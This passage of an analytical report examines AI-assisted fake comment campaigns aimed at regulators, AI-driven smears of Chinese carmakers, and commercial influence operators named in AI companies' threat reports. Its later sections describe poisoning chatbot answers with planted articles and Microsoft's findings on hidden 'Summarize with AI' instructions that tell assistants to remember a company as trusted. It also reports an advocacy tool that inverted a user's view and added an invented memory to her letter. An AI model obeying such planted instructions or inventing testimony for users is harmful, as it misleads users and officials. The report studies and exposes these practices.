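Carolina Political Review concluded that Williams had paid for an AI service to deceive the commissioners. Its evidence that AI was used was CiviClick's marketing, including a claim that the company's message generator makes emails 86% less likely to strike legislative staff as form letters. But the commissioners recognised these emails as a mass mailing straight away because they were nearly identical, and a template explains that similarity better than a language model does.

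Apparent forgeries have turned up in other energy disputes. Kowalski reported in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that Ohio regulators refused a permit for a 94-megawatt solar farm because of local opposition, even though many of the comments against it appeared to be fabricated.

### Real signers, invented reasons

In the campaign over the film studio merger, people wrote letters through a website and could read them before sending. Bonta and 11 other attorneys general had sued to stop Paramount Skydance from taking over Warner Bros. Discovery. In August 2026, Neighbors for Strong Communities began texting Californians. Its messages warned that Bonta's opposition could cost the state thousands of jobs, citing reports that Paramount's chief executive had threatened to move the studio elsewhere, according to The Intercept's *This Mysterious "Astroturf"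 Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger*. Influent supplied the letter-writing tool on the group's website.

Bonta was fighting a lawsuit, not collecting comments on a rule, so the letters could work only as political pressure on an official months away from an election. Tanner Kelly, a director and spokesman of the group, said the campaign was "not related" to that election.

When Rachel Antell, a documentary producer, thanked Bonta for trying to block the merger, the software returned a draft letter urging the opposite. The draft also included a made-up memory: "I remember a time when finding consistent work felt impossible." Antell wrote in The Contrarian that she had described no such time.

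Kelly also founded Influent. He calls the letters "AI-assisted" rather than AI-generated, and says the software helps people tell their "real" stories. Senders can review a letter before it goes out. Responding to the charge of astroturfing, he said "hundreds of real people" with real concerns had taken part. He also says the campaign operates independently of Paramount.

The chance to review the letter is a safeguard, and Antell caught the reversal because she read her draft. But it protects only people who read carefully, and supporters of the merger have less reason to. A supporter would find the expected conclusion at the end and might skim past a sentence about hardship that never happened. Bonta's staff would then read a constituent's real opinion backed by false testimony. Checking signatures would not expose the false testimony, because the sender did send the letter and would confirm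 that if Bonta's office called.

A visitor who favoured the merger and supplied a true story might have received a faithful draft. Influent's records could show how often the software invented things, if they include what each visitor typed, what the software wrote and what the visitor sent.

### Hidden sponsors

In all four campaigns, officials or reporters had to find out for themselves who was behind the letters. Organised campaigns can disclose who runs them. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, ran a message drive urging the same Bay Area board to support the water heater rule. It supplied the arguments, much as an industry group would, but Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules* carries the organisation's name and warns visitors that the agency may put their messages in the public record.

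Williams is the only one of the four clients whose identity is confirmed. The company acknowledged the North Carolina campaign after the commissioners started asking questions. Clevinger said that a third company had used his platform on Williams' behalf, but he would not name it. He played down CiviClick's own role, saying, "CiviClick does not run campaigns for anyone. We're a conduit."

That statement dates from September 2025. A month earlier, in the sponsored article, Clevinger had said of the South Coast campaign that "we conducted aggressive omni-channel outreach", and had called it gruelling work that needed meticulous planning. Both statements could be true, since a vendor can sell only software to one customer and a full service to another. But a company that finds the signatories and guarantees the results is an operator, which is how CiviClick's chief executive described its role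 in the South Coast campaign.

The Common Sense Coalition is a project of the Bay Area Council, a business group that paid for the use of Speak4. The council's members include Chevron, the refiner Phillips 66 and the Western States Petroleum Association. Green found in lobbying disclosures that Chevron gave the council about $150,000 between April and June 2026. During those months the council was campaigning against the water heater rule and for broader economic studies of the district's future rules, which could also help Chevron's refinery in Richmond.

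The disclosures don't establish that Chevron "helped back an AI campaign", as a photo caption in Green's article states. They give no purpose for the money, and the council's spokesman did not answer when Green asked. Chevron did not comment. The payments also came after the Chronicle had exposed the emails in March, so they are weak evidence of who funded the emails. The disclosures do show that a company with a direct interest in the rule was giving the council money while the council fought it.

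Less is known about Neighbors for Strong Communities. Its founders incorporated it in June 2026, about three months after Paramount launched its bid, and its address is a private mailbox at a UPS shop in Santa Monica. Several of its listed directors have worked as political consultants. Warner Bros. Discovery denied paying for the text messages, and Paramount did not respond to The Intercept's questions. Kelly says the campaign is "operated independently of Paramount" but declines to say who funds it.

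## Has AI been used to smear competitors?

Chinese police have described operators who used AI to publish hundreds of thousands of hostile articles about carmakers, but no police force or court appears to have shown that a rival paid for any of them. In the campaigns against regulators, by contrast, reporters could usually identify an industry that stood to gain, but only one letter was clearly written by AI.

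Public evidence has not proven that any company paid another to smear a rival with AI. Several companies have accused competitors of paying for smears, and some Chinese marketing firms reportedly sell them. In the best-documented attacks, the publishers had no client and posted sensational content to earn advertising or platform payments, a practice called traffic farming.

### The attacks on Chinese carmakers

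From July 2025, Xiaomi, Li Auto and Huawei complained to police in Yantai, Shandong province, about a stream of hostile articles on one online platform. Police reviewed more than 3,000 articles over four months. In December they announced 12 arrests, the seizure of over RMB 1 million (about $140,000) and the closure of more than 8,000 accounts, according to Mothership's *12 people in China arrested for spreading fake news about Xiaomi, Huawei* (2025).

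The operators used software to search for the brand names and AI to rewrite what it found. Zhejiang Legal Daily (2026) carried an example in a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. A driver had joked online about catching "a strange illness" since switching to a Li Auto. The driver now charged the car every day to save on petrol, and asked whether all owners of plug-in hybrids had the same problem. The rewritten version still seemed to come from an owner. It kept the opening, then complained that the new model had massage seats and a fridge but the same old battery.

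The operators bought the accounts, which were registered to real people, for a few tens of yuan each. Some of those people did not know the accounts existed. One had handed over a phone at a market after hearing that they would get a free stainless-steel basin for doing so. The operators ran the accounts through about 30 multi-channel networks, which are agencies that manage many creators and get favourable treatment from platforms.

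Xinhua reported that the companies blamed the articles for a drop of more than 5,000 cars in Li Auto's orders in August 2025 and a fall of about RMB 20 billion in its market value. The report does not separate the effect of the articles from the many other reasons carmakers lose orders.

A second case followed in March 2026, when police in Shanghai's Jiading district caught two people, surnamed Liang and Guo, who ran over 4,000 accounts from five computers and three virtual servers. Carmakers including Xiaomi, NIO and Volvo had complained. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), the pair's AI tools could produce more than 100 articles in five minutes. The pair published about 700,000 articles, which drew 80 million views and earned just over RMB 80,000 (about $12,000).

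A police officer told Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, that an AI rewrite could make a true story false. If an electric car caught fire because a collision had damaged its battery, the AI version would omit the collision, so the car appeared to catch fire during normal driving. Police said Liang and Guo knew they could not vouch for what the AI wrote, and posted it in bulk between 1 and 6 a.m., when the platforms' moderation was weaker.

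In the Shanghai case, RMB 80,000 works out to about RMB 0.11 (less than two US cents) for each of the 700,000 articles, or RMB 1 per thousand views across 80 million views. The average article had about 114 views. The 700,000 figure seems to include repeat postings, so a text posted on ten accounts would count ten times.

Earnings of 11 fen an article are too low to pay a human writer, so the business depends on producing many articles at almost no cost. A more selective operator can do much better per article. In *用AI洗稿造谣某公司,一网民被广州警方处罚*, Yan describes one person in Guangzhou who used AI to rewrite hostile comments about a single company between September 2023 and August 2024. About 230 posts drew 3.4 million views, an average of nearly 15,000 each. The person chose the company because rumours about it attracted readers, and police said the main aim was again income from the platforms.

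### Did a rival pay?

Some of the carmakers in the Yantai case had assumed that a competitor or an extortionist was behind the articles. Police told Xinhua that the money came from the platform, which paid more for articles with more readers. A married couple surnamed Gao, who led one of the two groups involved, received about 50 payments from the platform over several years, totaling RMB 1.8 million. Another group could make RMB 200,000 to 300,000 a month by posting about whatever was popular. Investigators said that groups of this new type neither extort money nor charge for their posts.

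In their statement, which Deep News reposted in English in *Xiaomi, Huawei, and Li Auto Report Cases* (2025), the police say the operators worked "solely to profit from platform traffic". The police also say investigators checked more than 100,000 financial transactions.

This is fairly good evidence that no rival paid. A lawyer for one of the affected companies told Xinhua that a charge of illegal business operations requires proof that somebody funded the posts, so the suspects did have a reason to hide a client. But regular payments from a carmaker or its agency should have stood out in a search of that size, and the platform's money is enough to explain why the suspects produced the articles. The police account may never be fully tested in court. By April 2026, nine suspects faced criminal measures for suspected misuse of personal information, which prosecutors can prove without establishing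 who benefited from the articles.

The Shanghai case is less settled. Liang and Guo said they wanted attention and platform rewards. Only newly registered accounts qualified for the rewards, so the pair abandoned each account once its payments fell. But RMB 80,000 across 4,000 accounts is RMB 20 per account, and at Yantai prices the accounts alone would have cost at least that much. The pair may have found cheaper accounts, the RMB 80,000 may be what remained after expenses, or somebody else may have been paying them. In April 2026 Internet Info Agency reported that police were still investigating possible "upstream companies", which could mean clients or account suppliers.

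Shanghai police handled 50 cases of online rumours about companies in the first months of 2026, involving 69 people, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). These city-wide totals don't help much, because the announcement does not divide the cases by motive. It also clearly leaves out most of the largest case, since it counts about 4,600 deleted items and 270 suspended accounts, far fewer accounts than Liang and Guo had between them.

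The motive behind an AI-written attack on a company matters because the attacker may be extorting the target rather than working for a rival. The OECD's *AI-Driven Blackmail Ring Uses Fake Content to Extort Chinese Entertainment Industry* (2026) summarises a case in which a group spread AI-made stories about celebrities and television shows, then sold the production companies "protection" that included removing the posts. Police arrested 12 people.

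Traffic farmers will use almost any subject that draws readers. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network that used AI-written scripts and invented headlines about the war in Ukraine. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that researchers traced more than 200 AI-written websites to a single group. Such sites often exist to collect advertising money or steal visitors' details. An investigator who finds thousands of AI-written articles about one carmaker should therefore consider traffic farming before suspecting a competitor.

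A small case from Shanghai more closely resembles work for a client. In March 2026 a leading hospital complained about a WeChat account called the "Academy of Medical Sciences Cell Centre". An article on the account claimed that the centre was treating kidney disease with stem cells in partnership with the hospital. Huanqiu reported that the partnership, the trial data and two patients' recoveries were invented. Police said an employee with no medical training had generated the article with AI. The account belonged to a media company that was trying to attract patients for other medical institutions it served. The company could earn a share of what those patients spent.

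In this case, police described a deceptive AI-written article, a commercial operator and businesses that stood to gain. But the article used the hospital's good reputation instead of attacking it, and police did not say that the other institutions had requested the article or knew about it. The employee and a manager received administrative penalties.

Reports of these cases usually do not identify a client. In June 2026 a media company in Jiangxi province apologised publicly after Li Auto reported it to police for generating false articles in bulk, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated False Content Leads to Legal Action and Public Apology in China* (2026). That summary, which is itself AI-generated, does not identify who, if anyone, hired the company. Internet Info Agency's *Over 4,000 Self-Media Accounts Smear NIO; Mastermind Arrested* (2026) names four accounts or groups of accounts that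 attacked NIO, and NIO has won rulings against their operators. The defendants were individual account operators rather than carmakers.

### When a company blames its rival

In January 2026 a Chinese blogger complained that a search for two electric car brands, Arcfox and Deepal, returned only AI-generated articles comparing them. Deepal's chief executive, Jiang Hairong, reposted the complaint and promised to collect evidence and take action against the industry's "black water armies", a Chinese term for people paid to post smears. Qiao Xinyu, a manager at Arcfox, replied that his company "has never engaged in malicious attacks". He blamed media outlets and other accounts for exploiting an earlier post by Jiang about Arcfox. Gasgoo's *Proliferation of "Arcfox vs. Deepal" AI Press Releases Prompts Responses* (2026) published both responses.

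The OECD's *AI-Generated Disinformation Targets Deepal S07, Company Vows Legal Action* (2026) records the episode as disinformation against Deepal. That may be right, but the evidence that AI wrote the articles seems to be that they read like AI writing, and Jiang did not say in reply who had ordered them. Qiao's explanation is also plausible, because someone who publishes articles for clicks can use a quarrel between two car brands to draw traffic without taking a side.

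Li Auto's chief executive, Li Xiang, accused a Japanese carmaker of hiring marketing accounts to disparage Li Auto's products and paying posters to flood comment sections, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). An executive at Dongfeng Nissan, a joint venture between a Chinese and a Japanese carmaker, responded that the company had always followed industry standards. Li Auto said it had secured evidence and would take legal action. That evidence would be more useful than anything the company has said publicly if it includes records of payments.

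American companies have taken similar accusations to court. The maker of Meowant, a self-cleaning litter box, sued its rival PetPivot for allegedly paying two TikTok influencers to post fake reviews. *Cat Fight Ends Up in Court*, an account of the case by the law firm Kelley Drye, found it unclear why Meowant thought PetPivot had directed the videos, although all of them linked to PetPivot's TikTok shop. The links suggest some business relationship, but they don't prove that PetPivot ordered the attacks, because an influencer who earns commission on sales through such a link has a reason to disparage a competing product without being told to. The known allegations concern paid influencers, and nothing suggests that AI wrote their scripts.

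The two companies settled on 15 May 2026, so no court will decide whether PetPivot paid for the reviews. Settlements are one reason the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that companies don't use AI to smear competitors. Another is that clients and operators both have good reasons to stay quiet. Samsung's campaign against HTC came to light through leaked documents, and a company running a similar campaign today could have AI write the posts without leaving any more evidence of who had paid.

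Companies that sell reputation monitoring estimate what percentage of a brand's critics are bots. These estimates deserve little weight unless the vendor publishes its method and error rate. The vendor benefits if its customers worry about bots, and software that classifies accounts by their posting habits can mislabel an angry customer as a bot. The Yantai accounts would be hard to classify anyway, because each was registered to a real person but run by someone else. Even a perfect count of bots would not show whether AI wrote their posts or whether a competitor paid for them.

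Some smears target software that ranks companies, and may never reach a customer. In June 2026 a federal court in Illinois allowed two car-shipping brokers, Montway and SGT, to pursue trademark and false advertising claims against a competitor, Nexus. The brokers allege that Nexus placed links to their websites on disreputable pages, with labels such as "online casino" and "heroin is a drug", so that Google would trust the sites less and rank them lower. In a commentary on the ruling, *Court allows TM and false advertising claims against "toxic backlink" SEO disparagement*, the legal scholar Tushnet (2026) calls this theory of harm "purely algorithmic" because it works even if no customer ever sees the links. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true, and they do not involve a language model. But the same idea applies to chatbots, which many people now ask what to buy.

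### Planting claims in chatbot answers

Many chatbots search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. Generative engine optimisation is the business of getting a client's material into those answers. Some of it is ordinary marketing, such as publishing clear and accurate information that makes a company's products easier for a chatbot to describe. It becomes deceptive when somebody publishes an invented claim on many accounts that appear unconnected. A chatbot that finds several of these posts may treat their agreement as confirmation.

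Reporters at China Media Group, the Chinese state broadcaster, invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9 for a consumer rights programme that aired in March 2026. They gave it absurd features, including "quantum-entanglement sensors", and uploaded more than a dozen promotional articles about it to an optimisation platform. Within hours, two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband to people who asked about wearable devices, according to *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026).

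ByteDance responded that its chatbot, Doubao, was unaffected by such systems. Alibaba said that the "core reasoning capability" of its Qwen model was not affected. This is a narrower claim, because a model can reason well and still repeat a false statement from a page it has just read.

The test shows that a dozen or so articles can be enough to get chatbots to recommend a product, but it was an easy case because nobody else had ever written about the Apollo-9 wristband and the advertising was the models' only source. An operator who wanted chatbots to call Xiaomi's cars dangerous would have to compete with a huge number of reviews, news reports and official documents. A small company with little written about it would be more vulnerable. The reporters also tested praise rather than smears, and the published account omits how often the models recommended the wristband and for how long.

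The same programme reported that some optimisation firms sell "competitor-smearing", which means feeding AI systems false information so that a rival's brand does worse in their results. CGTN (2026), which belongs to the same broadcasting group, also described a firm that claimed it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could place a product in the top three recommendations on virtually any AI platform.

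The offer CGTN reported, to damage a client's rivals, is the most direct sign of a market in AI smears for companies. The evidence is limited because CGTN named no buyer or victim, and sales claims in this business are unreliable, as LCX's were in the net neutrality campaign. Still, a firm that offers this service presumably expects demand for it. The supply of fake praise is already documented. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) reported that a Hangzhou court had penalised two AI providers over mass-produced product endorsements.

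Another method targets the memory of AI assistants, some of which store facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, a practice it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Clicking a button produced a summary, but it also sent the visitor's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If this worked, the assistant might favour that company weeks later, when the visitor had forgotten the click.

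Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct instructions of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor. The beneficiaries were easy to identify because each instruction has to name the company it promotes.

All 50 instructions in Microsoft's study were self-promotion. Microsoft lists "competitor sabotage" as a possible harm, but in its hypothetical example the assistant only recommends one invoicing service too often and says nothing bad about the others. Microsoft did not measure how much the instructions changed the assistants' answers. It said that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The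 study therefore shows that ordinary companies are willing to manipulate AI assistants in secret, but not that the manipulation works well or that companies use it against each other.

### The false lawsuit against Wolf River Electric

The clearest example of a company losing business because of AI-generated falsehoods seems to have begun by accident. In September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, discovered that Google was falsely telling people that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices.

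The attorney general had sued other solar companies in 2022, and Google's AI appears to have added Wolf River to the defendants. According to Wolf River Electric's complaint, *Summons* (2025), Google cited four sources for one version of the claim, two of which never mentioned Wolf River. The details changed with the wording of the search. One answer dated the lawsuit to 2022, another dated it to March 2024, and a third implied that Wolf River was among the companies that had returned over $300,000 to consumers. Google's search box also suggested "lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name.

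Wolf River's sales staff noticed more customers cancelling, and when asked why, the customers mentioned what they had read on Google. The company sued Google for defamation in March 2025. Its complaint lists $388,000 in terminated contracts. In letters to Google, it put its lost sales for 2024 at nearly $25 million, according to Deccan Herald. The smaller figure is more convincing because it consists of specific contracts, some with customers who gave a reason for cancelling. The larger one requires an estimate of how many people would have bought solar panels without the false claim.

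Google said that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it had acted quickly to fix this one. But when Deccan Herald's story appeared in late 2025, a search for complaints about Wolf River could still produce the false claim, along with advice to contact the attorney general.

A reader who sees an answer like this may not check the sources beneath it. In a separate case in Germany, Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected that defence and treated the AI overview as a statement in its own right, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal.

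Wolf River's chief executive, Vladimir Marchenko, said that some competitors "bring up the fake attorney general claims" when they meet potential customers, to persuade them not to hire Wolf River. This is second-hand evidence from a company that is trying to win a lawsuit, and Marchenko did not name the competitors. Their salespeople may also have believed the claims, which appeared at the top of a Google search.

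If his account is right, the salespeople were speaking openly for their own companies, so this was not an influence operation. They also had no need to hire one, because Google had already published the accusation and a customer who doubted it could look it up and see it in Google's AI output.

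## What do threat reports reveal about firms that sell influence?

Threat reports describe misuse that a company found and stopped. Meta has published them since 2017, OpenAI since 2024 and Anthropic since 2025. Police and reporters usually start with a suspicious article or letter and try to trace its author. An AI company can sometimes start with the operator's own instructions, drafts and even sales pitches, because an operator who uses its models leaves them on its servers. Together, the three companies have named several firms that run deceptive campaigns for clients. Nearly all of those campaigns were political, which may reflect what the investigators look for as much as what the firms sell.

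### Drafts and accounts

An AI company sees a campaign while somebody is still planning and writing it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a marketing company in the Philippines that used ChatGPT to write pitches with statistics for its covert campaign. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that a contractor in China uploaded a report on how to build fake accounts that platforms would not detect. The pitches and the uploaded report show what the operators intended, which an investigator at a social media platform would have to infer from how the accounts behave.

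An AI company can't track text once somebody copies it out of the chat. Anthropic says it can't see an operation after it goes live, and then relies on open-source research, public reporting and data from other companies. OpenAI's investigators search the internet for posts that match what the model wrote. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which they recognised an article on a Ghanaian news site even though somebody had removed the dashes and garbled the text. A thorough rewrite would have been much harder to find.

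A platform such as Facebook can tell where the managers of a page are, which accounts act together, what currency they use to pay for advertisements and who follows them. But it has to guess whether a person or a model wrote the text. In Meta's *Q1 2024 Adversarial Threat Report*, which covers six networks the company had removed, Franklin, Hundley and colleagues (2024) could say only that AI had "likely" produced some of one Israeli firm's comments.

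DiResta's *The AI propaganda bots are here* treats creating propaganda and distributing it as separate phases, and points out that even a large number of cheap posts still need people to spread them. AI companies and platforms don't normally see the contract between an influence operator and its client, so they can identify the operator more easily than the client.

An AI company also sees only its own users. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found that the wider effort used Chinese models running on the operators' own machines, where no AI company could read the prompts, and a commercial operator could do the same.

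### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic rate the reach of most of these operations on the Breakout Scale. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, designed it so that researchers could compare operations as they found them, using evidence that others can check. It has six categories:

- **Category One:** the content stays in one community on one platform.
- **Category Two:** it spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
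- **Category Three:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- **Category Four:** mainstream media amplify it.
- **Category Five:** celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
- **Category Six:** it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The scale measures how far content travelled, not how many people read or believed it. In one campaign, operators in several countries, including a for-hire actor in Pakistan, defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Their Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions each, but OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites in Argentina had published some of its articles. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that reach is at best an intermediate measure,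 and that an influence operation's effect is the difference between what people did and what they would have done without it.

The scale also suits some aims better than others. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works for operations meant to go viral but misses those that build relationships or join communities. It is also a poor fit for campaigns aimed at regulators. If Ostrel, the hypothetical maker of gas water heaters, sends ten thousand fake letters to one agency, nobody outside the agency may ever read them. The letters would belong in Category One if the agency ignored them and in Category Six if it weakened the rule, even though they spread equally far in both cases. A low category for the firms below is therefore weak evidence of how their methods would work on a dozen officials.

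### The operators

OpenAI and Meta both exposed STOIC, a political marketing and business intelligence firm in Tel Aviv, in May 2024. The firm used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments, which appeared on Facebook, Instagram, X and its own websites, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). On Facebook, its accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and "concerned" citizens, and commented on posts by news organisations and US lawmakers. Many of the comments were unrelated to the posts, and real users often replied that they were propaganda.

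Franklin and colleagues counted 510 fake Facebook accounts in the network, about one for each of the roughly 500 accounts that followed its Pages. The network appeared to have bought some of its followers and likes from Vietnam. Meta banned STOIC and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The firm did not immediately respond to the allegations, according to NDTV's *Meta Identifies Networks Pushing Deceptive Content Likely Generated By AI*.

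Neither OpenAI's statement nor Meta's report named a client. Most of the content on Facebook supported Israel in the Gaza war, but STOIC also attacked India's governing party and promoted the Histadrut, an Israeli trade union federation, according to a news story carried by Vulners, a security website. This mix of subjects suggests that STOIC had more than one client.

The Philippine company Comm&Sense Inc had ChatGPT read social media posts about President Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos, suggest themes for replies and then write the replies in bulk, usually in ten words or fewer. Dozens of TikTok accounts with almost no followers posted the replies under videos on five channels the company had set up to promote Marcos. On Facebook, the company aimed to swamp the comment sections of mainstream news outlets. It wrote several hundred comments for one news post, which received about 23,000 comments.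 None of the comments OpenAI found had ten or more likes, replies or shares, and most had none. OpenAI banned the company's ChatGPT accounts and believes the company then tried several times to come back.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a more patient, unnamed operator that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, all outside the United States. Claude wrote the accounts' posts and decided whether each persona should like, share, answer or ignore other people's posts. Nothing went viral, and that does not seem to have been the aim. The accounts promoted moderate political views over a long period and interacted with tens of thousands of real users. That figure does not show how many people paid attention, because an interaction could be as slight as a fake account liking a stranger's post.

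LKM Company, a French advertising agency, was behind the fake news sites in Anthropic's 2026 report. It ran about 70 sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the articles. The sites looked independent, but they shared hosting, and all their domains were registered from France within ten weeks in 2025. On 11 September 2025, several of them published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

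The Congo articles support Anthropic's view that LKM wrote for paying customers, because they typically backed one government and most of the network's early followers on X had ties to the country. But these 318 articles made up less than 4% of the network's output. Anthropic also found that LKM designed its articles to rank well in search results, with three or four internal links in each. An advertising agency could sell links from well-ranked sites to ordinary businesses, so LKM may have written some of the political articles just to fill out sites where it could sell links, though Anthropic did not report any such sales.

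BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold software for running campaigns. Its platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, and used voter records and census data to target people in all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies. BBS advertised it as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". One request was for a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account, but this does not show that he or his party ordered them. BBS also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success, so part of what Anthropic found may have been a demonstration for buyers.

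The platform's dashboard showed how many likes and views each target had received, including millions for one senior official. Anthropic could not verify these figures, and a client could not easily have done so either. BBS had a strong incentive to make them look good.

In Kenya, somebody using the names "SHANKI" and "Elkins Marketer" asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts that would look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping an increase in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was falling apart. The marketer used the same template, word for word, for retail brands. In one job, Claude turned a promotional broadcast into tweets that seemed to come from ordinary users, with a link in every fifth tweet.

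These retail posts are the closest example in the threat reports to an influence operation run for a company. They praised the client's products and, as far as Anthropic reported, did not attack a competitor. Anthropic did not name the brands or say whether they knew how the marketer was promoting them. It also gave two slightly different accounts of the operator, writing that it had removed "the organization behind" the account and that it did not know who the people involved were.

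| Operator | Country | Client | Output | Reach | Basis for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOIC | Israel | Not named by OpenAI or Meta | Articles and comments; 510 Facebook and 32 Instagram accounts | Category Two at most | Franklin and colleagues found links between the network and the firm |
| Comm&Sense Inc | Philippines | Not named; posts favoured President Marcos | Thousands of short comments; five TikTok channels | Category Two | OpenAI connected the accounts to the firm but did not explain how |
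| Unnamed operator | Not stated | Several political clients outside the US | Over 100 accounts on X and Facebook | No viral posts; contact with tens of thousands of real accounts | Anthropic inferred a commercial service from the separate messages for each client |
| LKM Company | France | Not confirmed | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Category Two | Shared hosting tied the sites to one account, which Anthropic traced to the firm |
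| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri | Turkey | Not confirmed; one request favoured Malaysia's prime minister | About 1,000 X accounts, a fake news site and false dossiers | Category Two | Anthropic found links to the firm, which sold access to the platform |
| "Elkins Marketer" | Kenya | Not identified; posts favoured the government and retail brands | Posts in batches of 50 | Category One | One account used the same template for both kinds of work; OpenAI supplied a tip |
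| Unnamed technology company | China | Probably provincial governments | Comments and images on X | Category One | OpenAI relied partly on work reports that the operators gave ChatGPT |

AI companies often name a firm without publishing all the evidence that connects it to the accounts, so readers have to take the connection largely on trust. For example, LKM's shared hosting explains how Anthropic knew that one operator ran all the sites, but not how it knew the operator was LKM. An AI company may have registration or payment details that would confirm the connection but prefer to keep them private.

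Firms that sell influence also buy from other suppliers. STOIC probably got replacement accounts from account farms as Facebook removed its old ones. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that influence operations now outsource work to freelancers and to contractors in other countries. It also describes about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan and left mostly dormant, probably to be used or sold once they had aged. Meta classed these under fraud, so the buyers may have been scammers, but an agency that wanted two hundred fake homeowners with believable histories could use similar accounts.

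An audience is hard to buy, but the Russian network Rybar already had 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel when a user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services Rybar could offer clients. The services included running social media accounts, placing paid articles in French-language media and supplying a network of amplifiers. The most ambitious proposal, for work in Africa, had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that this work had taken place.

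The same user once generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 on an account with 827. Most of the firms in the table could produce any amount of text but had no account with a comparably large following to post it.

### Why are the clients nearly all political?

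The reports contain less evidence about clients than they appear to. Investigators could link only one operator, the Chinese contractor, to clients in a particular part of government, and OpenAI describes that link only as likely. In most of the other cases, the main evidence about the client is whom the posts praised.

Perhaps few companies buy these services. A company that wants to defeat a rule can hire lobbyists and lawyers, and has more to lose than a political party if somebody exposes a fake campaign. Elections may also create more work. But companies such as Entergy and Samsung were paying for fake supporters long before language models existed, and it would be odd if they had lost interest just as the writing became easier. Seven operators are also too few to estimate how the market divides, especially as Anthropic says the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse" and that it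 chose them for being notable and novel.

The investigators' priorities probably matter more. OpenAI described covert influence operations in 2024 as attempts to "manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes". That could include a campaign against an efficiency standard, but an investigator who reads it will probably think first of elections and wars. Their leads also come from work on those subjects. DFRLab's research into posts about the Gaza war led Meta to STOIC, and Anthropic found LKM during wider investigations into influence operations in the region. None of these investigators had a particular reason to follow a dispute over water heaters. Chinese police investigated the attacks on carmakers because the carmakers complained.

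Platforms also remove many accounts without describing them in a threat report. Meta acted against about 1.8 billion fake Facebook accounts worldwide in the second half of 2025. In the same period, it removed only one network aimed at the European Economic Area for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. If Meta's automatic systems delete a few hundred fake accounts posing as customers of a heat-pump company, the public may never learn that the accounts were coordinated.

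Corporate campaigns are also easy to mistake for ordinary marketing. Copywriters routinely ask for 50 cheerful posts about a supermarket, and the posts become deceptive only when somebody publishes them under false names, which the AI company can't see. The Kenyan marketer's retail work came to light because the same account was also writing about the government. A minority of Comm&Sense's output was also commercial marketing, which OpenAI mentions only as a sign that the firm had several clients. If either operator had done only commercial work, the investigation might never have started.

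Advocacy platforms would be even harder to catch this way. If one of them used a language model to write letters to officials, the model's provider would see a business customer producing thousands of constituent letters, many of them genuine. The provider could not tell from the prompts whether the people named on the letters had agreed to send them, which was the main issue in the South Coast and Bay Area cases.

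Investigators' priorities and the work's resemblance to marketing seem to be better explanations than a lack of demand for why threat reports name few corporate clients. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes mainly from two operators whose commercial work investigators found by accident. There is no sign in either case that a company wanted to damage a rival or defeat a regulation.

### When the target is the AI industry

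The Chinese contractor's campaign did target an industry. Its staff posed as Americans on X and complained that AI data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. They used ChatGPT to write comments and comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auctions, in which power suppliers bid to be available at times of peak demand. They posted this material beside links to real news stories from sources that included a regional newspaper. Most posts attracted little or no attention.

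OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it needs data centres to train and run its models. Its report on the campaign calls AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership". The opening paragraphs of its June 2025 threat report had also promoted OpenAI's policy proposals to the US government. By publicising a Category One operation that had almost no audience, OpenAI made it easier for others to dismiss local opposition to data centres as Chinese propaganda.

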